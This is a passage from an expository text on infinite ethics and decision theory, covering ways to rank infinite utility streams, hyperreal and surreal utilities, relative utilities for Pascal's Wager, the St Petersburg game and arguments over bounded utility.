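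The simplest way to compare two streams is by their totals, but on the extended real line almost all the interesting totals are ∞. A second way is to compare their averages per day. A third is to discount later days and examine the difference between the streams as the discount factor approaches 1. A fourth, the overtaking criterion, ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some day onwards. This is the same as preference in the limit with a cut-off on the number of days.

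| Streams compared | Total | Average per day | Discounting that tends to none | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 1, 1, … | tie at ∞ | first better, 2 against 1 | first better, by an amount that tends to infinity | first better |
| 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … | tie at ∞ | tie at 1 | first better, by 1 | first better |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … | tie at ∞ | tie at 1/2 | first better, by an amount that tends to 1/2 | no ranking |

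The first stream in the top row is better every day, and only the total fails to show it. In the second row, the streams differ on a single day. The running total of 1, 1, 1, … is always 1 unit ahead, but this lead raises the average after T days by only 1/T, which tends to 0. Ord compares the total to a camera sensor washed out by a bright scene, and the average to a dark filter that restores large differences but hides small ones.

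Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* argues that total utilitarians who believe the universe contains infinitely many people would have to regard ending world hunger and causing a famine as equally good, because a finite change leaves an infinite total the same. Average utilitarians would face the same problem, since no human action could affect the average.

The last row is harder because the methods conflict. The running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …, and those of the other stream are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd day, and the two are level after every even day. Neither stays strictly ahead from some day onwards, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank them. Discounting favours the first stream because each of its units comes a day before the corresponding unit in the second. Its advantage is 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is about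 0.526 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.503 when γ is 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. An agent with any discount factor below 1 would give up some utility to have the first stream, while an agent that compares averages would give up nothing.

A delay can make a stream worse, although many people feel that the two streams are equally good because the second is only the first delayed by a day. Delaying the second stream by another day gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is the original stream without its first unit and is therefore worse by dominance. So at least one of the two delays must have made things worse. If both had the same effect, each lowered the value by half a unit, which is exactly the amount that discounting gives in the limit. Ord describes a larger effect of the same kind. Putting one neutral day before the stream 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1 unit worse on every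 day.

The methods can also all fail on the same case. Hutter describes a stream that has 1 for one day, 0 for two days, 1 for four days, 0 for eight, and so on, doubling each time. Its average never converges, because it keeps moving between values near 1/3 and values near 2/3. Compared with a steady stream of 1/2 a day, its total is ahead by 5 to 3.5 after 7 days, behind by 5 to 7.5 after 15 days, and ahead by 21 to 15.5 after 31 days. The lead keeps switching forever, by larger and larger amounts. Discounting does not rank the two streams either, because the lead also keeps switching as the discount factor approaches 1.

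Hutter proves that if the average reward from the beginning converges as the days pass, and the discounted value of the remaining future converges as the starting day moves later, the two limits are equal. The discounted value is scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. The result holds for every stream of bounded rewards and every discount whose weights never increase and have a finite total. The average can converge when the discounted value does not. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … the average tends to 1/2, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the discounted value alternates forever between about 0.526 and 0.474, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0.

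### People and days

If both the population and the future are infinite, the problem needs two cut-offs. In one example, infinitely many immortal people can live in either a good place or a bad place. Each day is worth 1 to each person in the good place and −1 to each person in the bad place. Under one plan, everyone starts in the good place, and at the end of each day one more person moves permanently to the bad place. Under the other, everyone starts in the bad place, and one person a day moves to the good place.

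On any given day, the first plan seems better because only finitely many people have moved and infinitely many are still in the good place. But for any given person, the second plan seems better because they spend a finite time in the bad place and the rest of eternity in the good one.

With N people who each live for D days, the total utility of the first plan is D × (N + 1 − D) if D is at most N, and N × (N + 1 − D) if D is larger. The second plan has the same total with the opposite sign. The first plan is worth 2,550 with 100 people and 50 days, and −2,450 with 50 people and 100 days. The first plan is better if there are at least as many people as days, and the second is better if the days outnumber the people by at least two. As with Jaynes's array, the description "infinitely many immortal people" leaves out the proportion of people to days, on which the answer depends. Someone who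 accepts the infinite population as a completed whole may reply that no proportion is missing, since the description determines who is where on every day. The plans are then well defined, but adding up utilities still does not rank them.

### Complete rankings

A ranking of streams is complete if, for any two, it ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good. Discounting by a fixed factor gives a complete ranking of all bounded streams. But the same unit of utility then counts for less on day 2 than on day 1, which many economists and philosophers consider unfair when the days stand for different generations.

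A fair ranking of streams should satisfy two conditions. Strong Pareto applies dominance to streams, so a stream that is at least as good as another in every period and better in some is better overall. Finite Anonymity requires that rearranging finitely many periods makes no difference to the ranking. Discounting violates Finite Anonymity because it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …. The long-run average violates Strong Pareto because it treats 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … as equally good. The overtaking criterion satisfies both conditions but leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

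The overtaking ranking leaves some pairs unranked, and Ord reports results by Zame (2007), Lauwers (2010) and Dubey (2011) that limit what ranking them can achieve. Any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice. This axiom of set theory allows mathematicians to assume that infinitely many selections have been made even when no rule could specify them. With it, they can prove that complete rankings of this kind exist, but nobody can state one explicitly, so no agent can use one. Complete rankings based on hyperreal sums have the same drawback.

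Ord cites a proof by Lauwers that strengthening Finite Anonymity to cover infinite rearrangements makes it contradict Strong Pareto. The delayed streams show why. Both 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other and the stronger condition ranks them equally, yet the first is better by dominance.

An incomplete ranking matters less if the agent has only finitely many streams to choose from. The overtaking criterion never ranks streams in a cycle, so a finite list always has at least one stream that no other beats, as with Armstrong's policies. If the only options are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, neither beats the other, and the agent needs some other reason to choose.

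## Number systems that contain infinite values

On the extended real line, wagering for God has the same expected value as tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, and an endless stream of 1s has the same total as an endless stream of 2s. These ties arise because the line has only one positive infinite number. Some other number systems have many infinite numbers, which an agent can add, subtract and multiply like ordinary ones. An agent who uses such a system can treat an option's value as infinite and still compare it with other infinite values.

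### Building the hyperreal numbers

One can build the hyperreal numbers from endless sequences of real numbers. The ordinary number 5 corresponds to 5, 5, 5, …, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … corresponds to an infinite number, ω (omega). Arithmetic works position by position, so adding 1 to ω gives 2, 3, 4, …, doubling ω gives 2, 4, 6, …, and subtracting ω from itself gives 0, 0, 0, …, which is 0. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 1/ω, which is infinitesimal.

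Sequences by themselves don't behave enough like numbers. Multiplying 1, 0, 1, 0, … by 0, 1, 0, 1, … term by term gives 0, 0, 0, …, although the product of two ordinary numbers is 0 only if one of them is 0. We also can't say which of the two sequences is larger, because each is larger at every other position. To solve this, we count certain sets of positions as "large". Two sequences represent the same number if they are equal at a large set of positions, and one sequence represents a greater number than another if its terms are greater at a large set of positions. If the odd positions form a large set, for example, then 1, 0, 1, 0, … represents 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … represents 0.

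The large sets have to satisfy four rules:

- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all the other positions is large, but not both.

The first rule ensures that changing finitely many terms of a sequence doesn't change the number it represents. The third ensures that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. The fourth, together with the others, ensures that for any two numbers a and b, exactly one of a < b, a = b and a > b is true.

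A collection of large sets that satisfies these rules is a free ultrafilter. A filter is a collection that satisfies rules like the second and third, and *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) defines an ultrafilter as a filter that no larger filter contains. When two sequences keep overtaking each other, the ultrafilter determines which is larger. The rules allow either the odd positions or the even ones to form a large set, so there are many ultrafilters. The axiom of choice guarantees that they exist, but *A game-theoretic derivation of the √dt effect* (2018) notes that nobody knows how to exhibit one.

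Any law of arithmetic that holds for the real numbers also holds for the hyperreals, provided it refers only to numbers and not to sets of numbers. So ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω/2 is less than ω. Laws about sets can fail for the hyperreals. For example, the finite numbers have upper bounds, such as ω, but no least upper bound, because if x is an upper bound, so is x − 1.

### Infinite sums

Ord defines the value of an infinite sum as the hyperreal number that its running totals represent.

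| Sum | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + … | 1, 3, 6, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1 + 2 + 4 + … | 1, 3, 7, … | 2^ω − 1 |
| 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |

The sum in the last row is 1 in ordinary mathematics, and the hyperreal value differs only by an infinitesimal. The sums in the other rows are all ∞ on the extended real line. With hyperreal values, an endless future with 2 units a day is worth twice as much as one with 1 unit a day, and losing a unit on a single day lowers the total by exactly 1.

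A stream can also have an infinite total that is small compared with ω. If a unit of utility arrives only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the stream is worth the whole-number part of √ω. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with finite energy could have infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between spells of activity. Ord puts the value of such a future at around log ω, so even a one in a million chance of an endless future without hibernation would be better. For example, if each hibernation lasts twice as long as the one before, the civilisation is awake for about 30 of the first billion years, whereas a one in a million chance of being awake throughout gives an expected 1,000 years awake.

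### Gambles

To value a gamble, Ord goes through the possible utilities in increasing order and adds up each one multiplied by its probability. In the St Petersburg game, prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1 to the sum, and all other whole numbers contribute 0. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. The nth total is ⌊log2 n⌋, the whole-number part of log2 n, so the game is worth ⌊log2 ω⌋. As before, the agent should pay any finite fee to play. But a half chance of a ticket is now worth half as much as a ticket, so the agent should no longer be indifferent between them.

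A probability p of an outcome worth kω has the value pkω. Each option in the following list is better than the ones above it:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| A quadrillion units for certain | 10^15 |
| A St Petersburg ticket | ⌊log2 ω⌋ |
| A one in a million chance of an endless life worth ω | ω/1,000,000 |
| A coin toss for the endless life | ω/2 |
| The endless life for certain | ω |

Ord calls an infinite number a "lesser infinity" if it is smaller than kω for every positive real number k. On this method, no gamble over finite prizes is worth more than a lesser infinity, so any positive real probability of ω is worth more than every such gamble. In finite terms, suppose the endless life is worth N and we leave out all St Petersburg prizes above N. The one in a million chance of that life is then worth N/1,000,000 and the St Petersburg ticket is worth ⌊log2 N⌋, so the chance is worth more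 once N exceeds 24 million.

The result depends on summing the game's expected value by prize size. Summing it toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. The ticket would then be worth a million times as much as the one-in-a-million chance of an endless life, so the agent should choose the ticket. The two sums correspond to different cut-offs, since a St Petersburg game with a top prize of N is worth ⌊log2 N⌋ and one with at most N tosses is worth N. Someone who uses infinite numbers still has to choose between the two sums.

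Adding by size of prize can also conflict with dominance. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game in every case. But if we count only prizes of up to 8, the St Petersburg game is worth 3 and the Petrograd game only 2.75, because its prize of 9 is over the limit. The St Petersburg game is ahead whenever the limit is a power of 2, and the Petrograd game is ahead at whole-number limits between powers of 2. So if the ultrafilter counts the powers of 2 as a large set, the St Petersburg game has the higher value even though it always pays less. Doubling every prize in the St Petersburg game also fails to double its value, which becomes 2⌊log2 ω⌋ − 2 instead of 2⌊log2 ω⌋.

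Ord recognises that the method doesn't handle doubling properly. To repair it, he suggests arranging a gamble's results from worst to best and adding up the utility over the whole range of probability except the best 1/ω. Doubling every prize then doubles the value, and the Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game by 1 − 1/ω.

But the repair removes the guarantee that any real chance of ω beats every gamble over finite prizes. Consider a game that pays 8^n units with probability 1/2^n, so that its nth result contributes 4^n to the expected utility. If N is a power of 2, leaving out the best results, with total probability 1/N, makes the game worth (4N² − 4)/3. For values of N between powers of 2, the game is also worth more than N². The game is therefore worth more than ω², and the agent should prefer it to a certain endless life worth ω. The original method values the same game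 at about ω^(2/3), much less than ω, so an agent using that method should prefer the endless life.

### Sums that depend on the ultrafilter

The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has the running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The total is (n + 1)/2 at each odd position n and −n/2 at each even position. The sum is therefore ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set under the chosen ultrafilter, and −ω/2 if the even positions do. If an agent must choose between a stream with these daily utilities and a stream of zeros, the choice of ultrafilter determines whether the first stream is infinitely better or infinitely worse than the second, and nothing about the stream favours either kind of ultrafilter.

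Ord considers three responses. One is to leave the sum undefined, as ordinary mathematics does. Another is to adopt a single ultrafilter, which gives every sum a value, but nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, so some of the values would be arbitrary and unknowable. The third, which Ord prefers, is to accept only what is true on every ultrafilter. On this approach, it is determinate that the sum isn't finite, that its absolute value is less than ω, and that adding 7 to one of its terms raises it by exactly 7. It is indeterminate whether the sum is positive, so the agent has no reason to prefer either stream.

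Some of the indeterminacy might disappear if we could average over ultrafilters. Intuitively, the odd positions are large under half of them and the even positions are large under the other half. The two resulting values, ω/2 + 1/2 and −ω/2, average to 1/4, which several established methods for summing divergent series also give. Ord leaves this as a suggestion because an average over all ultrafilters is hard to define.

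### What the numbers add

Ord shows that the overtaking criterion makes exactly the comparisons of streams that hold on every ultrafilter. If stream A's running total is ahead of stream B's from some day onwards, A is ahead on all but finitely many days, and those days form a large set on every ultrafilter. If B is level or ahead on infinitely many days, those days form a large set on some ultrafilter, and A isn't better on that ultrafilter.

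Treating infinity as a number therefore adds nothing to the determinate ranking of streams, and Ord says someone who only wants the ranking should probably use the overtaking criterion. The numbers do measure how much better one stream is than another, and an agent can multiply them by probabilities. A 0.3 chance of 3 units a day is worth 0.9ω, and a 0.8 chance of 1 unit a day is worth 0.8ω. But an agent who compares expected totals after N days gets 0.9N and 0.8N, and makes the same choice.

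If the agent fixes an ultrafilter, the hyperreal sums rank every pair of streams. Real numbers couldn't represent such a ranking. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) cites a proof by Basu and Mitra that no real-valued utility function represents a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. The paper also shows that such a complete ranking can place one stream strictly above the other for almost all pairs, so it need not treat the difficult cases as ties. However, nobody can state such a ranking explicitly, as the previous section explained.

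Ord thinks that infinite values deserve to be treated as numbers, even though they mostly reproduce what a study of the finite totals would show. A critic could say that the hyperreals are only a way of talking about how finite totals grow, or "asymptotics in disguise". Ord replies that one could say the same of irrational numbers. Mathematicians can define π by a sequence of fractions, and they could avoid treating it as a number by saying that a circle has no exact area and that there are only polygons whose areas approach a certain size. This would make mathematics far more cumbersome, and Ord thinks that refusing to treat infinite values as numbers would do the same.

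The analogy supports using hyperreals for convenience, but it is a weaker reason to think that an option has one particular infinite value. Polygons drawn inside a circle and polygons drawn around it lead to the same π, and finding it doesn't require choosing an ultrafilter. The value of the St Petersburg game, however, depends on what we count. It is ω if we count tosses and ⌊log2 ω⌋ if we count prizes.

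In the hyperreals, an infinite version of Jaynes's array keeps a definite shape, such as 5ω columns by 7ω rows. For that shape, his formula for finite arrays gives a probability of 9/14 − 1/(14ω) that the column number is less than the row number. An agent could use this result to decide whether to buy the ticket without taking a limit, although someone still has to supply the numbers 5 and 7.

### Choices built into the method

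Ord admits that there is no principled reason to measure infinite sums by ω in particular. The value also depends on the unit of time. A stream that gives 1 unit of utility every hour is worth ω if we add it up by the hour and 24ω by the day. Ord suggests that ω may be a unit chosen by convention, as a platinum rod once served as the metre. Such a convention is enough if the agent measures every stream in the same way, but it doesn't settle how to compare a stream of days with a gamble over prizes, because a convention about days doesn't determine which prizes to count.

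A related problem is that the sum is meant to cover all the finite positions and no others, but a sum up to ω also includes infinite positions such as ω − 1. Stopping earlier, at ω/2, would still cover every finite position, but it would include infinite ones too. The same is true of any infinite stopping point, because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal.

The method also can't directly add up a stream whose daily utilities are infinite, as its own results can be. Suppose a world contains infinitely many people and produces ω units of utility every day. Multiplying ω units by ω days gives ω². But a world that produces 1, 3, 5, … units on successive days has running totals of 1, 4, 9, …, so it is also worth ω², even though it produces less utility every day. Ord suggests extending the cut-off in space and time together, but such a method would still value the two worlds equally.

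The method also has difficulty with utility that arrives continuously, because it uses the total only at whole-number times. If each day brings half a day of pleasure followed by half a day of equally intense pain, the total is 0 at the end of every day and positive at every noon. The method values this stream at 0, but using the totals at noon would give a positive value. For utility spread through space, the method needs a starting point from which to count outwards, and Ord notes that our universe is widely thought to have no privileged centre.

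Finally, the hyperreals don't solve problems in which the agent has infinitely many options or choices. In Yudkowsky's waiting problem, stopping on "day ω" would be worth 1 − 1/2^ω, but the agent can stop only on finite days, and never stopping is still worth 0.

### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses a different system, John Conway's surreal numbers. Each surreal number is the simplest one that fits between two sets of numbers already constructed. For instance, 1 is the simplest number greater than 0, and ω is the simplest number greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The simplest number that is greater than every whole number but less than ω is ω − 1. The definition of ω therefore distinguishes it from the other infinite numbers, and constructing it doesn't require choosing an ultrafilter.

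A number system that contains infinite values doesn't show that an agent should maximise expected utility with them. Decision theorists usually justify that rule with a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options by expected utility. The standard theorem relies on the continuity axiom, which infinite values violate. When a reader raised this problem online, Ord replied that a version of the theorem probably holds for hyperreal values, but that checking this would take some care.

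Chen and Rubio prove such a theorem for surreal utilities by allowing the probabilities to be surreal too. If salvation is worth ω, a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit is exactly as good as a 1/ω chance of salvation, so a form of continuity holds. Bartha (2007) had suggested in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that surreal probabilities might make this possible. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences about gambles with infinitesimal probabilities, which ordinary coins and dice cannot produce.

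In the coin-toss version of Pascal's Wager, suppose again that God exists with probability 0.01 and that outcomes other than salvation are worth 0. Wagering outright is worth 0.01ω and tossing a coin is worth 0.005ω, so the agent should wager outright. Adding finite earthly values doesn't change this, because the difference between the two options, 0.005ω, is greater than every finite number. Hyperreal values give the same result.

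The theorem covers only problems with finitely many states, so it applies to the Wager but not to the St Petersburg game. Extending it would require a definition of infinite sums. The usual definition fails even for 1 + 1 + 1 + …, because the surreal numbers ω, ω − 1 and ω/2 are all larger than every running total, and there is no smallest such number.

A more recent theorem, in Pedersen and Alexander's *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), covers infinitely many states. They consider gambles whose payoffs are all real numbers but may be unbounded. They call an agent's preferences coherent if no finite set of exchanges that the agent accepts leads to a loss of a specified kind, such as a loss in every state. McGee's bets don't show that an agent is incoherent in this sense, because it takes infinitely many of them to guarantee a loss.

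The theorem applies to complete rankings of a collection of gambles that includes every fixed payoff and every sum or multiple of its members. If such a ranking is coherent, expected utilities in some number system that extends the reals can represent it. The theorem requires no continuity axiom or upper bound on payoffs. Pedersen and Alexander also prove that any coherent but incomplete set of preferences can be extended to a complete one. The expected utilities add up exactly, so the Petrograd game is worth 1 unit more than the St Petersburg game, and doubling every prize doubles the value. The payoffs must be real numbers, so the theorem does not cover an infinitely good outcome such as salvation.

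If infinite numbers obey ordinary arithmetic, an agent whose values add up exactly must give different values to some gambles with identical prizes and probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a coin and then plays a St Petersburg game with a second coin. One ticket pays 2 units if the first coin lands heads and twice the St Petersburg prize if it lands tails, and another ticket does the reverse. Each ticket pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, just like the St Petersburg game. But the two tickets together always pay 2 units plus twice the prize. If the tickets and the game all had the same value v, then 2v would equal 2 + 2v, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic.

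The theorem guarantees that numbers exist for an agent who already has coherent preferences, but it doesn't determine which preferences the agent should have. An agent unsure whether to prefer a St Petersburg ticket or a Pasadena ticket plus a fixed sum can't use the theorem to decide.

### Ratios instead of values

Bartha avoids infinite numbers larger than ∞ by using ratios to compare outcomes. The relative utility U(A, B; Z) measures how much better A is than a baseline Z, as a fraction of how much better B is than Z. If A is as good as a 30 per cent chance of B with Z otherwise, then U(A, B; Z) is 0.3. If the agent would give up A for any positive chance of B, then U(A, B; Z) is 0 and U(B, A; Z) is ∞.

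This definition starts from preferences between gambles and doesn't assume that anything has infinite value in itself. Pascal argues that people should risk everything earthly for salvation because it is infinitely good. For Bartha, calling salvation infinitely good relative to earthly goods just means that the agent would take such risks. The argument then shows believers that their preferences are consistent, but it gives people who don't share those preferences no reason to wager.

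Bartha drops the continuity axiom, keeps the other standard axioms, and proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should then maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. In Pascal's Wager that outcome is salvation, which has a relative utility of 1, and every earthly outcome has a relative utility of 0. With the same probabilities as before, including a one in a thousand chance that the person who goes out for a hamburger later wagers for God, the results are:

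| Act | Extended real line | Hyperreal or surreal value | Utility relative to salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager outright | ∞ | 0.01ω | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | ∞ | 0.005ω | 0.005 |
| Have a hamburger | ∞ | 0.00001ω | 0.00001 |
| An act with no chance of wagering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on which outcome is the baseline. Relative to an earthly outcome, the first three acts would all have a utility of ∞ and tie again. Relative to salvation, earthly differences disappear, so two ways of wagering that differ only in their earthly comforts would tie at 0.01, whereas their ω-based values would differ (0.01ω + 5 and 0.01ω + 3). Bartha's method can recover the difference by discarding dominated options, choosing a new baseline and calculating again.

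Bartha argues that this also answers Hájek's dilemma, the problem of finding a value for salvation that can't increase when something is added to it but does fall when the probability of salvation is halved. A coin toss for salvation has half the relative utility of certain salvation. And since the method never places salvation at a point on a scale, such as ω, there is no larger number, such as ω + 1, to represent a better reward. One could still ask why nothing could be infinitely better than salvation. Bartha replies that the ratios allow for such a thing but don't require it, so someone can consistently hold that salvation is the best possible outcome.

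The method and ω-based values lead to different choices when infinite rewards differ in quality. Suppose an agent can choose between a 0.02 chance of Jackson and Rogers's mild heaven, worth ω, and a 0.01 chance of their ecstatic heaven, worth 100ω. With ω-based values, the first option is worth 0.02ω and the second ω, so the agent should aim for the ecstatic heaven, as in the finite versions.

Bartha proposes a "Parallax Postulate", under which anything better than an infinitely good outcome has a relative utility of 1 compared with it, as seen from an earthly baseline. The name comes from astronomy, where very distant stars show no shift against each other as the Earth orbits the Sun, even if some are much further away than others. An agent who accepts the postulate would not give up a certain mild heaven for a 99.9 per cent chance of the ecstatic one if failure meant an ordinary finite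 life. Given a choice between a 0.02 probability of the mild heaven and a 0.01 probability of the ecstatic one, this agent aims for the mild heaven because it is more likely. Bartha recommends the postulate as prudent but doesn't claim that rationality requires it. The method works without it, and an agent could instead set the ratio between the heavens at 100.

Relative utilities can also handle infinite punishments, because the agent can take damnation as the baseline and never has to subtract one infinity from another. Suppose god A exists with probability 0.01 and god B with probability 0.05. Both reward believers with heaven, but A sends everyone else to hell, while B leaves them with an ordinary finite life. If heaven is worth ω and hell −ω, believing in A is worth 0.01ω and believing in B is worth 0.05ω − 0.01ω = 0.04ω. The agent should then believe in B, accepting a 1 per cent chance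 of hell in return for a 5 per cent chance of heaven. Under the Parallax Postulate, everything other than hell has a relative utility of 1, so believing in A scores 1 and believing in B scores 0.99. The agent should then believe in A, and Bartha notes that this favours the harsher god.

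## Preference axioms and bounded utility

Bartha can treat salvation as infinitely better than every earthly good because he drops the continuity axiom. Decision theorists who keep the axiom often put an upper bound on utility, so even an endless reward has a finite value. Continuity alone excludes infinite values, but arguments for a bound need further assumptions about gambles with infinitely many prizes.

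### What the axioms permit

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that four axioms are enough to make an agent rank gambles by expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided both gambles otherwise lead to the same result.
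- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The first three axioms allow infinite values. For example, an agent could rank gambles by their probability of salvation and use earthly comforts only to break ties. The continuity axiom rules this out. Let A be a cheque for $1, B a cheque for $2 and C salvation, and consider a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If p is 0, the gamble is A, which is worse than B. If p is positive, an agent who considers salvation infinitely good prefers the gamble to B. No value of p makes the gamble and B equally good, as continuity requires.

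This proof doesn't show that utility must be bounded, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws that conclusion from essentially the same proof in its entry on the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose we give some baseline outcome a utility of 0 and a better outcome C a utility of 1. If an outcome D is better still, continuity guarantees that for some probability q, a gamble that gives D with probability q and the baseline otherwise is exactly as good as C. The utility of D is then 1/q. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of D is as good as C, for example, D has a utility of 1,000. Since q is positive, 1/q is finite. But q can be as small as we like for sufficiently good outcomes, so the utilities need not have an upper bound. An agent who values n days of life at n units satisfies all four axioms, as long as each gamble has only finitely many prizes.

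*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell, 2023) argues that Leonard Savage's 1954 theory limits how good any outcome can be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, it says, sets no such limit but doesn't allow a single gamble to have prizes of unbounded utility. The encyclopedia entry instead says that both theories imply a bound.

Its conclusion does follow if the continuity axiom also covers gambles with infinitely many prizes. If utility is unbounded, a St Petersburg game is possible, and any positive chance p of playing it is better than a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit. A game that stops after N tosses is worth N units, so a chance p of playing the stopped game is worth p × N, which exceeds 1 when N is greater than 1/p. The full game is better than the stopped one, so continuity fails just as it did for salvation.

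Savage's theory counts as an act every rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, including rules that assign ever larger prizes to ever less probable states. Kennaway (2020), in *Utility need not be bounded*, recounts that Savage did not know his axioms implied bounded utility when he formulated them. Peter Fishburn later proved it, and Savage included the result in the second edition of his book. In the rival theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent cannot construct gambles at will, and utilities can be finite but unbounded.

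### What a St Petersburg ticket could be worth

An agent with unbounded utility might try to avoid the problem by assigning the St Petersburg game an infinite value. Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no outcome could be worth exactly as much as a ticket for the game. Every outcome is either no better than some finite prize or better than all of them. In the first case, the ticket is better than the outcome. In the second, having the outcome for certain is better than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite prize.

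No new outcome could have the value of the St Petersburg ticket, so the argument applies whether utilities are real numbers, hyperreals, surreals or something else. By contrast, a ticket that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and a mint could produce a coin with that value, although none exists.

Ord's hyperreal values face a specific problem. His first method values the St Petersburg ticket at ⌊log2 ω⌋. A hibernating civilisation's endless future could also be worth exactly ⌊log2 ω⌋. An agent who compares these values would be indifferent between the two, even though the civilisation's future is infinitely good and the ticket is certain to pay a finite prize.

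The tie makes sense in the finite versions. If we exclude prizes above N, the ticket is worth ⌊log2 N⌋, and we can compare it with a future of the same value. With N equal to 1,024, both are worth 10. The ticket usually pays less than 10, but it sometimes pays 16, 32 or as much as 1,024, and these larger prizes make up the difference. In the infinite version, the calculation still gives a tie, even though every possible prize is worth less than the future and none can make up the difference.

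Pedersen and Alexander's theorem avoids this conflict because it covers only gambles with real payoffs. A gamble can then have infinite expected utility, but no outcome has infinite utility to compare with it.

### Paying to avoid information

Russell and Isaacs also use the St Petersburg game in a money pump. Lin values dollars linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. Someone in another town offers her $100 to exchange it for ticket B, which is for a separate game with the same prizes. The trip costs $50, so she would come out $50 ahead, and she goes.

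Before Lin makes the exchange, she learns that ticket B has won $16. She values ticket A, which is still unresolved, more than any finite sum, so she would rather keep it than have $116. She goes home with ticket A and $50 less than she started with. She would have done the same whatever ticket B had won, so she could have foreseen that the trip would be a waste of money.

Foresight does not always help. In another version, someone will tell Lin what ticket A has won and then offer to exchange it for ticket B if she pays $100. She knows she will accept the offer whatever ticket A has won, because every possible prize is finite. Learning the result will therefore leave her with ticket B and $100 less. Beforehand, she considers the two tickets equally good, so she would rather pay $50 to avoid hearing the result. But she could have listened, kept ticket A and paid nothing.

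A finite cut-off changes Lin's decisions. Suppose both games stop after 1,000 tosses, so that each ticket is worth $1,000 before anyone knows the result. On the first trip, Lin should make the exchange if ticket B has won more than $900. This happens about once in 512 trips, but the prizes are then so large that the trip is worth about $939 on average after the fare. Without a cut-off, no result of ticket B is large enough to justify the exchange, even though the ticket is so valuable because of its possible large prizes.

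Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any division of the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in some, the agent must prefer it overall. Given any possible result of A, Lin prefers B, and given any possible result of B, she prefers A, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

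Savage had already proposed the principle for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for accepting it don't depend on the list being finite. People who violate the finite version can also end up paying to avoid information, or rejecting advice from a better-informed friend who shares their values. Many ordinary questions, such as exactly what one will see out of a window, have no finite list of possible answers.

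Arntzenius and colleagues hold that rational agents may choose dominated options in infinite problems. For example, Eve can improve on every finite list of apple pieces. Russell and Isaacs answer that Lin's problem is different, because staying at home is better than going and keeping ticket A, and no other strategy dominates staying at home. Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that each of an agent's choices can be rational even if together they lead to a loss. Russell and Isaacs reply that if this defence works for Lin, it works just as well for people who violate Savage's finite principle.

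### Infinite values without unbounded growth

Russell and Isaacs derive a requirement they call Limitedness, which is weaker than a bound on real-valued utility. It forbids an endless sequence of gambles or outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some fixed baseline. Someone could use such a sequence to construct a gamble like the St Petersburg game.

Limitedness allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. In one example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so she prefers whichever gamble gives the aquarium a higher probability, and uses the probability of the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate continuity, but they satisfy Limitedness because a probability can double only finitely many times before it exceeds 1, and she can move from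 the park to the aquarium only once.

The following examples show that continuity and Limitedness are separate requirements. The continuity column considers only gambles with finitely many prizes.

| Preferences | Continuity | Limitedness |
|---|---|---|
| n days of life are worth n | satisfied | violated |
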